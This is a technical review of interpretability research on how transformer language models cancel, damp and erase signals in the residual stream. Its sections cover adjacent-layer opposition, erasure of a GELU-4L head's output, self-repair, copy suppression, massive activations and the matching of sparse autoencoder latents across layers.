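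To test whether one layer responds directly to another, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output in the next layer's input. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, almost in proportion to the change. When they removed the output, the cosine became positive, especially in early layers. Most of the opposition seems to come from the MLP blocks, since their outputs oppose those of earlier attention and MLP blocks, while attention outputs tend to reinforce each other.

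One possible cause is that blocks receive no information about the length of the stream. A layer might write too much so that its output has an effect, and the next layer might then correct the excess. But adjacent layers also oppose each other in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream. That should make the length more predictable and reduce the need for such corrections.

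Patrawala and colleagues prefer an account they call propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses attention to gather context and removes the ones that don't fit. At the last part of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

Some of the results fit this account. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, tend to show more opposition than ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers had a cosine below −0.1 at a newline, compared with 7.6 at "sustainability". This count also grew by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

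They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. A response of −1 means that the layer cancels the change completely, and a response of 0.5 means that it strengthens the change by half. The responses clustered near −1 and 0.5 in the 50 response directions that carried the most of the previous layer's output, so they concluded that layers cancel some parts of the output and reinforce others. They did not test whether the cancelled parts were rejected proposals.

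### Too soon to be clearing up after use

If layers delete features to free space, or because the features are no longer needed, there is no reason for the deletion to happen at the very next layer. A model could use a feature written at layer 10 until layer 15 or 30 and then clear it. If layer 11 immediately reverses part of the feature, almost no component can read that part. The propose-and-reject explanation doesn't have this problem, because a wrong candidate is useless from the start.

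The lack of opposition between distant layers is weaker evidence against clearing after use. Suppose 20 later layers each removed 1 percent of an early output's original length. Together they would remove a fifth of it, but if all the outputs were equally long, the cosine between each later output and the early one would be only −0.01. Clearing this slow could easily be missed in the average, especially if the same layers also wrote related content in a similar direction.

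### Opposition to almost any direction

Under propose-and-reject, a layer should oppose the previous layer's output because of what that output contains. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by replacing the previous layer's output with other vectors and running the next layer again. They excluded the first token, the five dimensions in which layers write most strongly, and each layer's average output, because these can dominate the cosines.

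They first separated a layer's response to the previous layer's output from what it would have written anyway. In Llama-3.2-1B, when the previous output was missing from the next layer's input, that layer wrote 0.257 times the output's length along its direction. When the output was present, the layer wrote 0.502 less, for a net of −0.245. They call this reduction damping. The 0.257 also offers a simple explanation for the positive cosines that Patrawala and colleagues saw when they removed an output, since the next layer may write along that direction by default and not as a response to the removal.

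Next, they replaced the previous output with a random vector of the same length, and the layer damped it by about 0.43. If the layer had damped the real output by that amount, the net result would have been 0.257 − 0.43, or about −0.17, which is 70 percent of the actual cancellation.

A third test used random vectors with the same statistical spread as the previous layer's outputs. These vectors resemble that layer's usual output but contain nothing specific to the current token. The table gives results for the six models with the strongest cancellation.

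| Model | Net amount written along the previous output | Cancellation left at the rate for a random direction | Cancellation left at the rate for a typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.245 | 70% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.189 | 57% | 95% |
| OLMo-1B | −0.172 | 59% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | −0.146 | 55% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.137 | 69% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.131 | 59% | 91% |

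More than half of the cancellation in these models would occur for any direction. Most of the rest comes from each layer's general tendency to cancel the kinds of vectors the previous layer writes, regardless of what that layer wrote for the current token. At most 12 percent of the cancellation depends on the previous layer's actual output for that token.

The result is less clear in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, where cancellation is weak. The random-direction rate accounts for only 40 to 50 percent of the cancellation in these models, which met a condition Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting their claim. But the models damped typical outputs of the previous layer even more than the real output, so the excess over a random direction still isn't evidence that cancellation depends on content. Without the exclusions, the result for typical outputs held in only four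 of the six models in the table.

Oh and colleagues found similarly broad opposition in ungated models. They broke down each MLP block's response to small changes into directions it opposes and directions it strengthens. In most blocks of their 405-million-parameter models, the opposed directions made up more than nine tenths of the response, measured by squared size. When they randomly reassigned write vectors among neurons, the share was about half.

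Broad damping also helps explain why only adjacent layers seem to cancel each other. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's ten gated models, MLP blocks damped an output from two layers back at 90 to 95 percent of the rate for the previous layer's output. But the layer in between had usually removed some of that older output already, and attention was writing more in the same direction, so the net cosine was close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.06. Immediate reversal may not need a special purpose to explain it, because each layer damps most of what it receives and the effect is clearest in the newest output.

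### Harmful and helpful parts

An average over whole outputs could hide whether a layer removed bad proposals and kept good ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore split the MLP part of each output into the contributions of individual neurons. They called a contribution harmful if adding a little more of it would raise the model's loss, and helpful if it would lower the loss. These labels were meaningful, since suppressing the most harmful 2 percent of contributions improved predictions, while suppressing the most helpful 2 percent made them worse.

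Harmful contributions made up 34 to 40 percent of the output in the seven models tested. The next MLP block damped them at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate of helpful ones, whereas propose-and-reject predicts that harmful ones are damped more.

To check that their test could have found a difference between harmful and helpful contributions, Dam and Gopalakrishnan added an artificial "rejector" that removed a quarter of the stream's component along each of the 64 most harmful contributions at a token. The test detected the rejector in every model. In six of the models, the real difference was no larger than a rejector removing 0.6 percent would produce. In OLMo-1B, it was at most what a rejector removing 6.4 percent would produce.

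Because propose-and-reject relies on attention to judge the context, the comparison was repeated on whole layers, including attention, in two models. Harmful contributions were damped 1.002 times as much as helpful ones in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.999 times as much in Llama-3.2-1B. The artificial rejector would have raised these ratios by about 0.5.

They also revisited the two clusters of responses that Patrawala and colleagues had taken as a sign of selectivity. Using the same model and text, they chose the response directions that carried the most of the layer's output at a different token. Both clusters appeared again, although the positive one was smaller. The clusters therefore don't show that a layer responds selectively to the particular output it receives.

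### How closed gates produce the damping

Each closed gate lets only a small negative signal through, but a model has many closed gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan attributed the damping of the previous output to different groups of neurons in the ten gated models. Neurons with closed gates and weights that look like enrichment accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the damping. The share can exceed 100 percent because similar neurons with open gates reinforce the previous output and offset part of the damping.

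They then removed the negative signals. First, they set the output of closed gates to zero in one MLP block at a time, without changing that layer's input. Then they trained the models further while gradually reducing these outputs to zero throughout the network, so that the other neurons could compensate. The table shows the average cosine between adjacent layers.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
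|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.184 | −0.222 |
| Closed gates set to zero in one block | −0.029 | +0.032 |
| Further training, closed gates reduced to zero | +0.021 | +0.148 |
| Further training, gates unchanged | −0.170 | −0.181 |

The first intervention adds little to the split by neuron, because it switches off the neurons that do the damping. The training result is more informative, because the open neurons could have learned to restore the opposition but did not.

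The modified models predicted text somewhat worse, so general damage might have caused the change. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained two other versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B that kept the negative signals but lost about as much accuracy. One randomly dropped outputs from open gates, and the other capped them. Their cosines stayed at about −0.18 and −0.22, so worse predictions alone do not remove the cancellation.

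Training from scratch gave less consistent results. Small models with ordinary gates had an average cosine of about −0.03. Of four versions without the negative signals, three had positive cosines and one still had a cosine of −0.02. These versions matched the ordinary models' accuracy but needed about 50 percent more training text to do so. Cancellation between adjacent layers therefore doesn't seem essential for good predictions.

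GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have no gates, and their damping comes from active neurons with opposed read and write vectors, the type Oh and colleagues found to be common. Gated and ungated models both damp most directions, but through different neurons. In OLMo-1B, the main source of damping changed during training from neurons with open gates and opposed weights to neurons with closed gates and aligned weights.

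### What this leaves of feature-specific erasure

A cosine of −0.2 between adjacent layers is poor evidence that a model deletes particular features, because unspecific damping could also produce it. Such damping affects useful and useless content alike, as dilution does. But damping works by subtraction, so it lowers the projection ratio, which dilution leaves unchanged.

Some selective effects remain. In three models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLP blocks damped directions for words that did not fit the context 4 to 14 percent more than directions for words that did. They also found that adding back the part of an output that the next MLP block had cancelled harmed predictions 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding an equally long vector along an output from another document. The cancelled part may have contained wrong information, but later layers may also have adapted during training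 to a stream without it.

Their tests do not directly check whether layers clear features after use. A feature that has already been used may neither help nor harm the prediction, so comparing harmful with helpful contributions could miss its removal. Averages can also hide rare deletions. If a layer removed 20 percent of each of 99 features and all of the hundredth, the average removal would be 20.8 percent, close to the 20 percent expected if it damped every feature equally.

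One of their results counts against the idea that later layers generally clear early features. In three models, they drew random vectors that resembled typical first-layer outputs and measured how strongly later MLP blocks damped them. If those blocks were clearing old information, they should damp these vectors more than random directions. The blocks damped them less, by 0.34 compared with 0.46 for random directions in Llama-3.2-1B, and by 0.13 compared with 0.31 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The vectors were artificial, so a block could still erase a particular early feature when it appears in real text.

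Finding a feature that a later layer selectively erases requires tracking one written vector at a time and comparing it with a random vector of the same length added at the same layer. If the later layer lowers the projection ratio of both to 0.8, it has damped them equally. If it lowers the random vector's ratio to 0.8 and the feature's to 0.1, general damping cannot explain the difference.

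## Interventions that trace a written signal to the component removing it

Layers damp almost any vector, so a fall in a feature's projection ratio does not show that the model erases that feature specifically. Stronger evidence comes from tracing one written vector to the components that erase it, then removing it from their inputs to see whether the erasure stops. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this for one attention head in a four-layer model. The experiment is the clearest causal evidence of erasure so far, but the head may write nearly the same vector for every text, in which case erasing it deletes little information.

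The closest parallel in larger models is a set of huge values that early layers write at a few positions and late layers cancel. Researchers have also linked erasure to late MLP blocks that lower the score of the leading prediction and to attention heads that suppress copying, but these blocks and heads mostly act to correct predictions the model is still forming.

### Following one head's output through GELU-4L

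GELU-4L is a small language model trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, so it has no built-in tendency to repeat the current token.

Janiak and colleagues' definition of erasure also requires other components to read the written vector before a later one cancels it. To find candidates, they ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data. For each attention head and MLP block, they calculated the projection ratio, which is the share of its output vector still present in the residual stream.

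The most striking result was for L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, both numbered from zero). After this head wrote its output, the median ratio stayed close to 1 through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 91 percent of it. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so in a quarter of cases the heads overshot by 13 percent or more.

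Components can write in opposite directions by accident, as in the earlier example of five directions on a circle, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the copy of the stream that these heads use to compute their values, which determine what a head extracts from each position. The heads still attended to the same positions, and every other component received the normal stream.

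Blocking the path moved the median projection of each head's output onto L0H2's output close to zero, and 0.91 of the vector remained after the attention block instead of 0.12. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. This fraction of the vector then fell somewhat in the remaining layers, so later components seem to remove part of the vector if layer 2 leaves it in place.

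Blocking the path does not rule out general damping, because damping also depends on a vector being present. The timing is better evidence against damping, since almost all of the loss occurred in a single attention block. Damping should have reduced the vector in layer 1 too, unless other writes replaced what was lost. Janiak and colleagues did not run the more direct check of adding a random vector of the same length.

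### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate how much each component contributes to a prediction. The final stream is a sum, so once the final normalization scale $\sigma$ is fixed, each component's output $c$ makes its own contribution to the logits. Its contribution to the difference between the logits of tokens $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{(u_A - u_B) \cdot c}{\sigma},$$

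where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens.

These contributions add up correctly, but they can mislead about which components matter. Suppose a head's output adds 2 to the logit of "bottom", and later heads read that output and write its negative, subtracting 1.8. Direct logit attribution assigns the first head a contribution of 2, although removing it would lower the logit by only 0.2. The later heads appear to suppress "bottom" strongly, although they are only cancelling the first head's output.

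Janiak and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30 samples of training text. At every position, they calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. They did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that disappeared when the path from L0H2 was blocked. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70. The slope of the fitted line was −0.61, so on average the erasing heads removed about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

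That is less than the 91 percent they removed from the whole vector. The two figures can differ because a logit difference depends on only one direction in the stream, and the heads may cancel that direction less completely than others.

They then wrote four prompts to show how the method can fail. They chose tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

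| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition ending in "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

In each case, direct logit attribution assigned L0H2 a substantial part of the difference. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length. If L0H2 had been using the cupboard prompt to favour "bottom", its contribution should have dropped, but it barely changed on any of the four prompts. When they did the same to the head with the highest attribution on each prompt, its contribution changed sharply.

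They recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers. They also recommend using activation patching, because it also measures effects that pass through later components.

### L0H2 may write almost a constant

The test with unrelated text also raises a problem for the erasure result. If L0H2's contribution to these logits doesn't depend on the head's input, its output may be close to a fixed vector. A fixed vector carries no information about the input, so cancelling it would be more like removing an offset than deleting a feature.

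A fixed vector is also much easier for attention heads to cancel. At each position, a head's attention weights add up to 1. If every position contains the same vector $v$, then, ignoring differences in normalization, the head extracts

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_{OV}\, v = W_{OV}\, v$$

wherever it attends. The head does not need to attend to its own position, as it would to cancel a feature found only there.

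The four prompts test only four directions, so L0H2's output could still vary along other directions. Janiak and colleagues call the invariance unusual but do not measure how much the whole vector changes between inputs. That measurement would show whether the erasing heads remove information.

They also do not identify a component that uses L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it, or report whether blocking the erasure worsens predictions. It is therefore unclear whether this erasure is the memory management that Elhage and colleagues proposed. If it is, some later component should write to the cleared direction, and blocking the erasure should interfere with that component.

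Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one head in one model. No one seems to have published the same path-blocking test for a single head in a larger model. The closest experiments change a whole layer's output in the next layer's input. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's opposing output changes to match, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan attribute most of that response to general damping.

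### A signal can be redundant without being erased

The transformers in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* provide a useful contrast, because here the researchers removed the signals themselves. Each of these models has two layers and one attention head per layer. The final stream is

$$e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attention outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the MLP outputs. The tests covered 17 models that need both attention layers to sort correctly, with 500 random sequences for each.

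In one test, the researchers let the first MLP block read $a_1$ and then subtracted $a_1$ from the stream. In all 17 models, the top prediction stayed the same at least 98.5 percent of the time, and 99.9 percent on average. In another test, they left $m_1$ in the stream until the second layer had read it, then subtracted it just before the output. Twelve models still made the same prediction at least 91 percent of the time. In the other five, agreement fell to between 2 and 47 percent. Four of those five had been trained on the largest range of numbers, 1 to 1,024.

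Comparing only the top prediction makes this a lenient test. Subtracting a vector also changes the length of the residual stream, which changes how strongly normalization scales what remains. If all the logits grow or shrink in proportion, the model's confidence changes but its top prediction stays the same.

These results show that $a_1$ is redundant after the first MLP block has read it, but not that the model erases it. In the unmodified model, $a_1$ may remain in the stream with a projection ratio of 1 even though later components do not use it. In a related test, the second attention layer in 13 of the 15 models attended to almost the same tokens when it received only $m_1$, and sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points. This suggests that the second layer had learned to read the processed signal in $m_1$, so the model did not need to erase $a_1$.

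A redundant signal can therefore persist just because it does no harm. To show that a model clears a feature after use, an experiment has to show that no component uses the feature after a certain point and that a later component removes it. The sorting experiments show the first for $a_1$, and the GELU-4L experiment shows the second for L0H2's output.

### Late MLP blocks that lower the leading prediction

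Some larger models contain MLP blocks that counteract predictions from earlier layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found them in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit changed.

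When an attention layer was ablated, a later one often began to contribute more, partly making up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. McGrath and colleagues suggested that these blocks perform erasure or memory management.

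A small model can distinguish erasure from self-repair. Suppose an early component writes $x = u$ and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the later response.

| Type of response | $f$ when $x$ is present | $f$ when $x$ is ablated | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. In the intact model, $x$ has no effect on the output under erasure but supplies the whole output under self-repair. An ablation with no effect therefore can't distinguish the two unless the researcher also checks what the later components do in the intact model.

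The real network compensated partially. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the Hydra effect and the weakened opposition from MLP blocks together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that directly added 1 to the leading token's logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.3. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variation in the later layers' response, almost all of which came from MLP blocks.

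These blocks partly meet the definition of erasure because they respond to a written signal by opposing its effect. But the token they oppose is still the model's top prediction, so they only weaken a signal the model is about to use. McGrath and colleagues also measured one logit, and a block can lower a token's logit without removing the vector that raised it. Their ablation also changed the input of every later component, so an MLP block could have responded to another component's reaction instead of to the attention layer itself. Blocking a single path, as in GELU-4L, avoids that ambiguity. The evidence fits negative feedback on the current prediction better than it fits clearing old features.

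Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Later layers compensated in models of several sizes and families, but incompletely and inconsistently, and they sometimes overcompensated. A few neurons were responsible for most of the MLP erasure on a given prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts. In GELU-4L, by contrast, six heads consistently oppose L0H2.

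They also found that part of the apparent compensation involves no later component at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization scales before and after ablation, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

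$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and ablating the head lowers the scale by about 2 percent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit drops by only 0.21, as if later components had made up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 percent of self-repair, so a small ablation effect is even weaker evidence of erasure than it seems.

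### Heads that suppress copying

Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, near the end of the model's 12 layers, also opposes a signal from earlier components. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Copy Suppression* with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared in the text. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

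The head's weights support this account for most of the vocabulary. For 85 percent of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the 10 it suppresses most. For 96 percent, when the stream predicts the token, the head's attention score is highest for that same token. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the output probabilities moved.

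Copy suppression also produces self-repair. If ablation stops an earlier head from predicting a name, the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair that followed.

This effect in larger models comes close to selective erasure, because the head opposes one specific prediction and does so only when that prediction is present. The prediction determines where the head attends, but the content of the head's output comes from the earlier position, so the head isn't simply reading the written vector and returning it with the sign flipped. If the model predicts a word that has not yet appeared, the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to and does not suppress the prediction. McDougall and colleagues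 also found that the predicted token's unembedding direction only partly controls these heads, so they don't detect exactly the same signal they cancel.

The head also seems to correct the output rather than free room by clearing information that has already been used, since "love" is a poor prediction from the start. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to prevent overconfidence, to correct naive copying, or to counter the repetition that tied embeddings encourage. They measured each head's direct effect on GPT-2 Small's overconfidence and found that L10H7 reduces it, while most other heads increase it. This fits the overconfidence explanation but doesn't exclude the others. Tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which don't have them.

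### Huge values written early and cancelled late

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream at a few token positions become several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These are called massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values, which then stay almost unchanged through most of the network. Near the end, one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign.

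The table counts attention and MLP blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are MLPs.

| Model | Number of blocks | Cancelling blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 78, 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 79 |

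In the four Qwen models, the blocks that write the values are between 8 and 14. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise traced the values in Qwen3-4B to the MLP block of layer 7. After that layer, the stream at the first position kept almost the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

Massive activations occur mainly at the first position and at punctuation such as full stops. In all seven models, more than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger them when placed first. Their values are consistent, so a late block can easily cancel them by writing nearly the same negative vector every time, as Heimersheim and Turner expected for the first position.

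Before they disappear, the values also seem to help create attention sinks, which are positions that many heads attend to regardless of meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first MLP block's output at the start-of-text token in Llama 3 8B prevents the sinks from forming.

Massive activations therefore fit the definition of erasure better than the other effects in large models, though the evidence has one gap. Sun and colleagues identified the cancelling blocks from their outputs, but did not test whether the blocks stop cancelling when the huge values are removed from their input. The weights offer some support, since the MLP blocks that write and cancel the values share an unusual structure in which a few output entries respond very strongly to one input direction.

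Even so, this erasure removes little information, because the values are nearly the same for every input. It also comes too late to free much room for later layers. More likely, cancelling the huge values helps by making the rest of the stream readable again before the output. If the huge values have a combined length of 1,000 and everything else has a length of 50, normalization leaves everything else with about 5 percent of the input's length.

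Some models don't follow this pattern. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports a spike at the last layer of Gemma-7B, and the values keep rising before the output in the baseline model of *Multi-Gate Residuals*. Models can also work without such large values. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that normalizing each block's output reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, while predictions improved slightly.

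The best hint that later layers remove a feature after it is used comes from models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that huge activation values appear as isolated peaks just before ordinary attention layers when those layers are rare, but stay high from one such layer to the next when they are more frequent. In a plain residual sum, a peak can disappear only if a later block adds values that cancel it, so these models seem to remove the peaks when no ordinary attention layer follows soon. Hiding a peak from the block that follows it would test whether that block is responding to the peak.

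## Features that drop out of sparse autoencoders from one layer to the next

Experiments like the one on GELU-4L trace a single vector written to the residual stream. Researchers can follow thousands of features at once by training a sparse autoencoder at each layer and looking for latents with no counterpart in the next layer. Many latents drop out this way at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, nearly seven in eight have no close match after the first layer. But the share depends heavily on what counts as a match, and a latent can lack a match even though its feature stays in the residual stream at full strength.

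### Two ways to match latents

Decoder matching compares the decoder directions of latents in consecutive layers. If $d_i$ and $d_k$ are the directions of a latent in one layer and a latent in the next, each scaled to length 1, their cosine is $d_i \cdot d_k$. The pair counts as a match if the cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. This method requires only the dictionaries' weights, but it assumes that a feature keeps its direction from layer to layer.

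Co-activation matching runs both dictionaries on the same text and checks whether two latents are active on the same tokens. With $z_i$ and $z_k$ for their activations and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens, one version is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

The value is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. The more familiar Pearson correlation subtracts each latent's average activation first, which makes little difference for latents that are rarely active. Measuring co-activation requires no assumptions about directions, but two latents can be active together without representing the same feature.

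Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents from different dictionaries can have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or the reverse, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the stream perfectly. For example, one latent might respond to "bank" in texts about money and another to "bank" in texts about rivers. If both write the same direction, their cosine is 1, but they are never active on the same token. If a model instead always writes two perpendicular vectors together in fixed proportion, the latents for them have a cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1. The proof concerns two dictionaries trained at the same point in a model. There is even less reason to expect the two measures to agree between layers, where directions can also change.

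Suvorikova and colleagues also calculated co-activation for the case where a second dictionary splits a latent into several, each covering some of the original contexts and writing the same direction. If one of the new latents accounts for a share $p$ of the original's squared activation, its co-activation with the original is $\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.71 for each half of an even two-way split. Decoder matching would accept both halves, but a co-activation threshold of 0.95 would reject both because it requires a single successor with at least 90 percent of the squared activation.

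The choice of matching rule can change the result greatly. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that processes gene activity in single cells instead of text. With a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, only 2.5 percent of the latents in layer 0 had a match in layer 1, and none had one in layer 12 or beyond. Yet 98.4 percent of the layer 0 latents had a partner in layer 5 that was active together with them more than eight times as often as expected by chance. Neither criterion measures how much the model deletes, and the second is very loose, because one partner among about 4,600 latents is enough and it may represent a related feature, not the same one.

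### More than half of latents without a successor

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched sparse autoencoder latents between adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents per layer. They measured co-activation over 10 million tokens and said that a latent "disappears" if no latent in the next layer has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it. More than half of latents disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

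An experimenter set the threshold of 0.95 informally, by looking at pairs of latents with a given correlation and judging whether GPT-3.5's short descriptions of them meant the same thing, then raising or lowering the threshold accordingly. These descriptions are often wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 described a latent for the word "pad" as being about padding or cushioning. Such errors make matching latents look different and push the threshold up, which makes more latents appear to vanish.

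Balcells and colleagues tested whether the missing features might remain in the part of the next layer's stream that its dictionary fails to reconstruct. They projected this reconstruction error onto the decoder directions of latents that had disappeared and found no sign of the features. They concluded that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they split or merged with others.

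That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The stream is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, so if several latents in the next dictionary together rebuild the old direction, it will be missing from the error but still fully present in the stream. Projecting the whole stream onto the old direction would have been more informative. Latents also seem to split between layers in this model. A latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one in layer 4 specializes in evidence in court.

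Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer with different random seeds learn partly different latents, so some latents in one have no match in the other. The model cannot have erased any features between them, so their mismatch rate would be a natural baseline for the mismatch rate between layers.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced latents backwards using the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. For each latent active after a layer of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the most similar latent in the stream before the layer and in the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks. The largest group of latents had no active predecessor, though they acknowledge that this may be a matching error.

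Backward matching links each latent to its closest match in the previous layer, so it cannot be used to count latents without a successor. A latent in layer 10 might have a near-identical neighbour in layer 11, but if another layer 10 latent is slightly closer to that neighbour, backward matching records the other one as the predecessor. The first latent then has no recorded successor, although its direction has survived.

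Training a single dictionary on all layers is one way to avoid matching features between separate dictionaries. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer differed between tokens. Latents had been expected to stay active in later layers once they switched on. In larger models, they were active at more layers. Because these latents drop out of a shared dictionary, separate training cannot fully explain why latents drop out. But a shared dictionary may still represent one feature with different latents as the rest of the residual stream changes.

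### Latents for single tokens

Latents that respond to one particular word offer a more concrete test, because their feature is known. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for them among 3.9 million latents from six models. They took the 20 tokens that activated each latent most strongly and applied three rules:

1. The strongest activation $v_1$ must stand well clear of the second strongest $v_2$, with $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1 \ge 0.3$.
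2. At least 60 percent of the 20 tokens must be forms of the same word.
3. The token must be a complete word, not a fragment.

Of the 364 latents that passed in GPT-2 Small, 331 (91 percent) were in layer 0 and 17 were in layer 1. No later layer had more than four.

The dictionaries also change abruptly after layer 0. Cho and colleagues found that 86.8 percent of all latents in layer 0 had no latent in layer 1 with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0 percent lacked such a match. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B, where 82.8 percent were unmatched after layer 0, 51.9 percent after layer 1 and less than 5 percent in later layers.

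The GPT-2 Small dictionaries read the residual stream before each layer runs, as Balcells and colleagues describe, so the one for layer 0 receives only the token and position embeddings. A concentration of single-token latents there should be expected, and it doesn't show that the model deletes token identity in its first layer.

Decoder directions can also jump between layers without any deletion. Suppose the embedding of "Manhattan" is a vector of length 1, and the first layer responds to that token by adding a perpendicular vector of length 4. A dictionary for layer 1 can then use one latent for the sum of the two vectors instead of a separate latent for each. The new latent's cosine with the old one is $1/\sqrt{1 + 4^2}$, or 0.24, so the old latent has no match at a threshold of 0.3. But the projection ratio of the embedding is still exactly 1, and the new latent is active on exactly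 the same token.

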